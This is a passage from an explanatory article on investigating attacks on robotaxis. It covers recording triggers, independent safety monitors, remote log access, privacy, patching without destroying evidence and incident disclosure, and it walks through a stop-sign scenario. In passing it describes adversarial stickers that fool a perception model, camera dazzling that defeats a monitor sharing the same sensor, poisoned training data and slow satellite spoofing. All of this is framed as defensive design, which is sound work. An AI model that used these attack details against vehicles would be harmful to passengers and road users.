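Suppose a fleet of 2,000 robotaxis passes 600,000 stop signs a day, and the map and the perception model disagree at one in 2,000, mostly because of dirt, parked lorries and outdated maps. That would produce 300 recordings a day, totalling 1,500 gigabytes, or 0.75 gigabytes per car. These rates are invented, but the storage would still be manageable if disagreements were ten times as common. Keeping the same 14 seconds from all 29 cameras would be harder, at about 22 gigabytes per car per day.

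Triggers based on traffic can supplement this. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research on measures that might reveal danger before a crash, using a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash would rank as more dangerous than a randomly chosen normal drive about 88% of the time.

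That is reliable enough for deciding when to save data, since a false alarm only uses some memory, but it would be far too unreliable for deciding when to brake. Neither measure would have helped much at the stop sign, because the road ahead of the robotaxi may have been empty until the van appeared. The map check would have responded about 40 metres earlier.

### A second opinion, and somewhere safe to stop

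An independent monitor is a simpler system that checks the main software's plan and can override it. Its benefit depends on whether the two fail together. If the main software misses one vehicle in 100,000, the monitor misses one in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same vehicle only once in 100 million encounters. If both use the same camera, an attacker who dazzles it makes them fail together, and the monitor provides no protection.

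The monitor should therefore use different sensors where it can, but for a stop sign it has to rely on the map. The monitor also makes errors of its own, and each false alarm can make the car brake unnecessarily with another vehicle close behind.

A car that can't continue safely needs a fallback, termed a mitigated risk condition in the UN rules. A Canadian proposal gives the examples of stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space. Choosing among these can be difficult, as the Cruise crash showed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper on the UN rules lists several open questions, including what the car should record and report after it stops.

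At a junction the choice is easier. If the map shows a stop sign and the camera doesn't detect one, the robotaxi can stop at the line and then go on. A mistaken stop delays it by a few seconds and occasionally causes a minor collision. The choice is harder when the camera detects a stop sign that isn't on the map. If the car always obeyed such signs, it would stop in the middle of the road for the one in the researchers' hamburger advertisement, but if it ignored them all, it would drive past a temporary sign at roadworks.

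### One clock

In the earlier timeline, the stop sign disappeared and the remote connection opened 0.4 seconds apart, too close together to tell which happened first. If the car logs intrusion alerts and driving decisions on one clock, accurate to a thousandth of a second, the log will show the order of events that close together.

This is among the cheapest measures, because cars already need synchronised clocks to combine camera and lidar data. But an alert records only when the detector flagged something, and a patient intruder may have been inside the network for a month by then.

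### What all this costs

There is little measured evidence about a complete design of this kind in production cars. The logging tests on general-purpose computers don't show how many more attacks investigators could identify with the whole design.

In *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, welcomes the new UN rules but warns that excessive recording would raise cloud storage costs, complicate vehicles and delay compliance across the supply chain. It gives no figures, and its members would do much of the work. Still, the objection has some force against recording everything, though less against the measures above, most of which store a few bytes per decision or a few seconds around a disagreement.

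### Letting investigators in and keeping intruders out

Some measures that help investigators would also help attackers. Remote access to logs is the clearest example. If an investigator can read the robotaxi's logs from her office within an hour, nothing gets overwritten while the car waits in a police yard. But every remote connection also gives attackers another possible way into the car's systems.

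The car can reduce the risk by encrypting the recording, sending it to a fixed address and accepting no commands in return. Anyone who wants the full raw data has to plug in a cable. EU rules already forbid wireless access to the event data recorder, so the car would send ADS data or hashes instead. This design removes the remote entry point, but an intruder could still block the outgoing copy, and the server that receives copies from the whole fleet becomes an attractive target. Such a server can easily be left unprotected, as happened with the exposed Volkswagen location data.

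Letting someone command a car remotely is more dangerous than letting them read its data. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UK paper describes remote termination, which disables a car's automated features until somebody lifts the order. An operator needs this power if it discovers a hacked update, but an intruder with the same power could stop every robotaxi in a city during the evening rush. Requiring approval from two people in separate departments would make such an attack harder, though it would also delay a genuine emergency stop by a minute or two.

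### Better records of strangers

More detailed records contain more personal data. UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers that monitor vehicle logs to respect the privacy of owners and drivers, particularly by obtaining their consent. The wording does not mention a robotaxi's passengers or the passers-by its cameras film.

The usual solution is for the car to constantly overwrite its raw images and keep them only when something triggers a recording. The separate encryption keys described earlier would limit how much of a recording an investigator could read.

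The drawback is that the vehicle erases data on some attacks before anyone asks for it. The slow satellite spoofing described earlier might not trigger anything for a minute and a half. Keeping a small summary for longer, such as the once-a-second difference between the satellite position and the position estimated from the wheel sensors, would capture that attack. But the summary would need protection if it included the positions themselves.

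### Patching without wiping

After a hacked update, passengers are in danger until their cars are patched, but the patch can overwrite the best evidence. A car with two storage areas for software can avoid part of this conflict by installing the patch in one and keeping the hacked version in the other. For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, the second copy takes up 20 gigabytes, which is an affordable amount of storage.

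The company can also take a few cars out of service. If 2,000 robotaxis are affected, it might park 20 unpatched and disconnected, preferably including any that had crashed, and patch the other 1,980 immediately. The 20 have to stay off the road until a specialist has copied their data.

Both measures have gaps. Harmful code held only in working memory disappears when the car restarts, and the next routine update will overwrite the older storage area unless somebody locks it. The robotaxi that hit the van may also have been one of the 1,980. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A step to preserve evidence would fit well in such a plan, before the step that sends out the patch.

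### Telling the authorities

A full report of a weakness shows the authority what to fix, but an attacker could use the same details to plan an attack. The more authorities receive the report, the more likely it is to leak. But if only one receives it, others may keep approving cars with the same faulty part.

Authorities already share some information through DETA, a secure UN database. An April 2026 proposal for automated lane-keeping systems would have them upload what manufacturers had done about critical incidents within 14 days, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157 Special Interest Group (UNR157) reports to GRVA*. A report could therefore have two parts. The first would go to all authorities at once and give the affected function, the number of vehicles and the temporary protection. The second, with the images and the exact pattern, would go only to a few named experts until a fix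 was ready or a deadline passed.

A disclosure deadline works well for ordinary software, which programmers can often repair in weeks, but it may not work for a learned model. Retraining might take months, and the new model could fail on a slightly different pattern. Publishing the pattern after 90 days would let anyone with a printer reproduce it, while keeping it secret for two years would leave other manufacturers unable to test their own cars. A reasonable compromise would be to share the pattern confidentially with every manufacturer and publish only the fact that such patterns work.

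None of this helps the van driver, whose expert isn't an authority and would still need the company's cooperation or a court order.

### Back at the junction

Suppose the robotaxi had all of these measures. It approaches the sign at 50 km/h. When it is forty metres away, its perception model scores the altered sign 0.58 for a speed limit and 0.31 for a stop sign. The map shows a stop sign, so the car brakes at 2.4 m/s², stops at the line, saves 14 seconds of images and reports the disagreement. The van drives past, and that afternoon someone from the road authority photographs the stickers and removes them.

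This is the best outcome, but it depends on the map being up to date. If the town put up the sign last month and the map doesn't include it yet, the robotaxi finds no disagreement and drives on, and the crash happens as before. This time the investigator has much more evidence.

| Question | Where she would look | What she could learn |
|---|---|---|
| What did the software register? | The perception output | A speed-limit sign, scored 0.58 |
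| Which model produced that? | The model's hash and the register | Whether it was the approved version |
| Were the stickers there at the time? | The raw camera images | Their position and appearance as the car approached |
| Did they change the decision? | Repeated runs of the same model, with and without them | How often each version of the image leads to a stop |
| Did anyone connect to the car? | Connection records and intrusion alerts | Any recorded connection, and whether it came before the error |
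| Could poisoned data have played a part? | The history of the training images | Suspicious groups of signs, and who supplied them |
| Had the company considered altered signs? | The safety case and test results | What it knew, and which risks it accepted |
| Why was the map out of date? | Map versions and the road authority's notices | Whether anyone had told the company about the new sign |

The limits described earlier still apply to the connection records and the repeated runs.

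The last two rows may matter most to the van driver, and neither requires a recorder. If the company's own tests had shown that the model often missed altered signs, and the company knowingly relied on a map that was a month out of date, he would have a strong argument that the company was careless, regardless of who placed the stickers.
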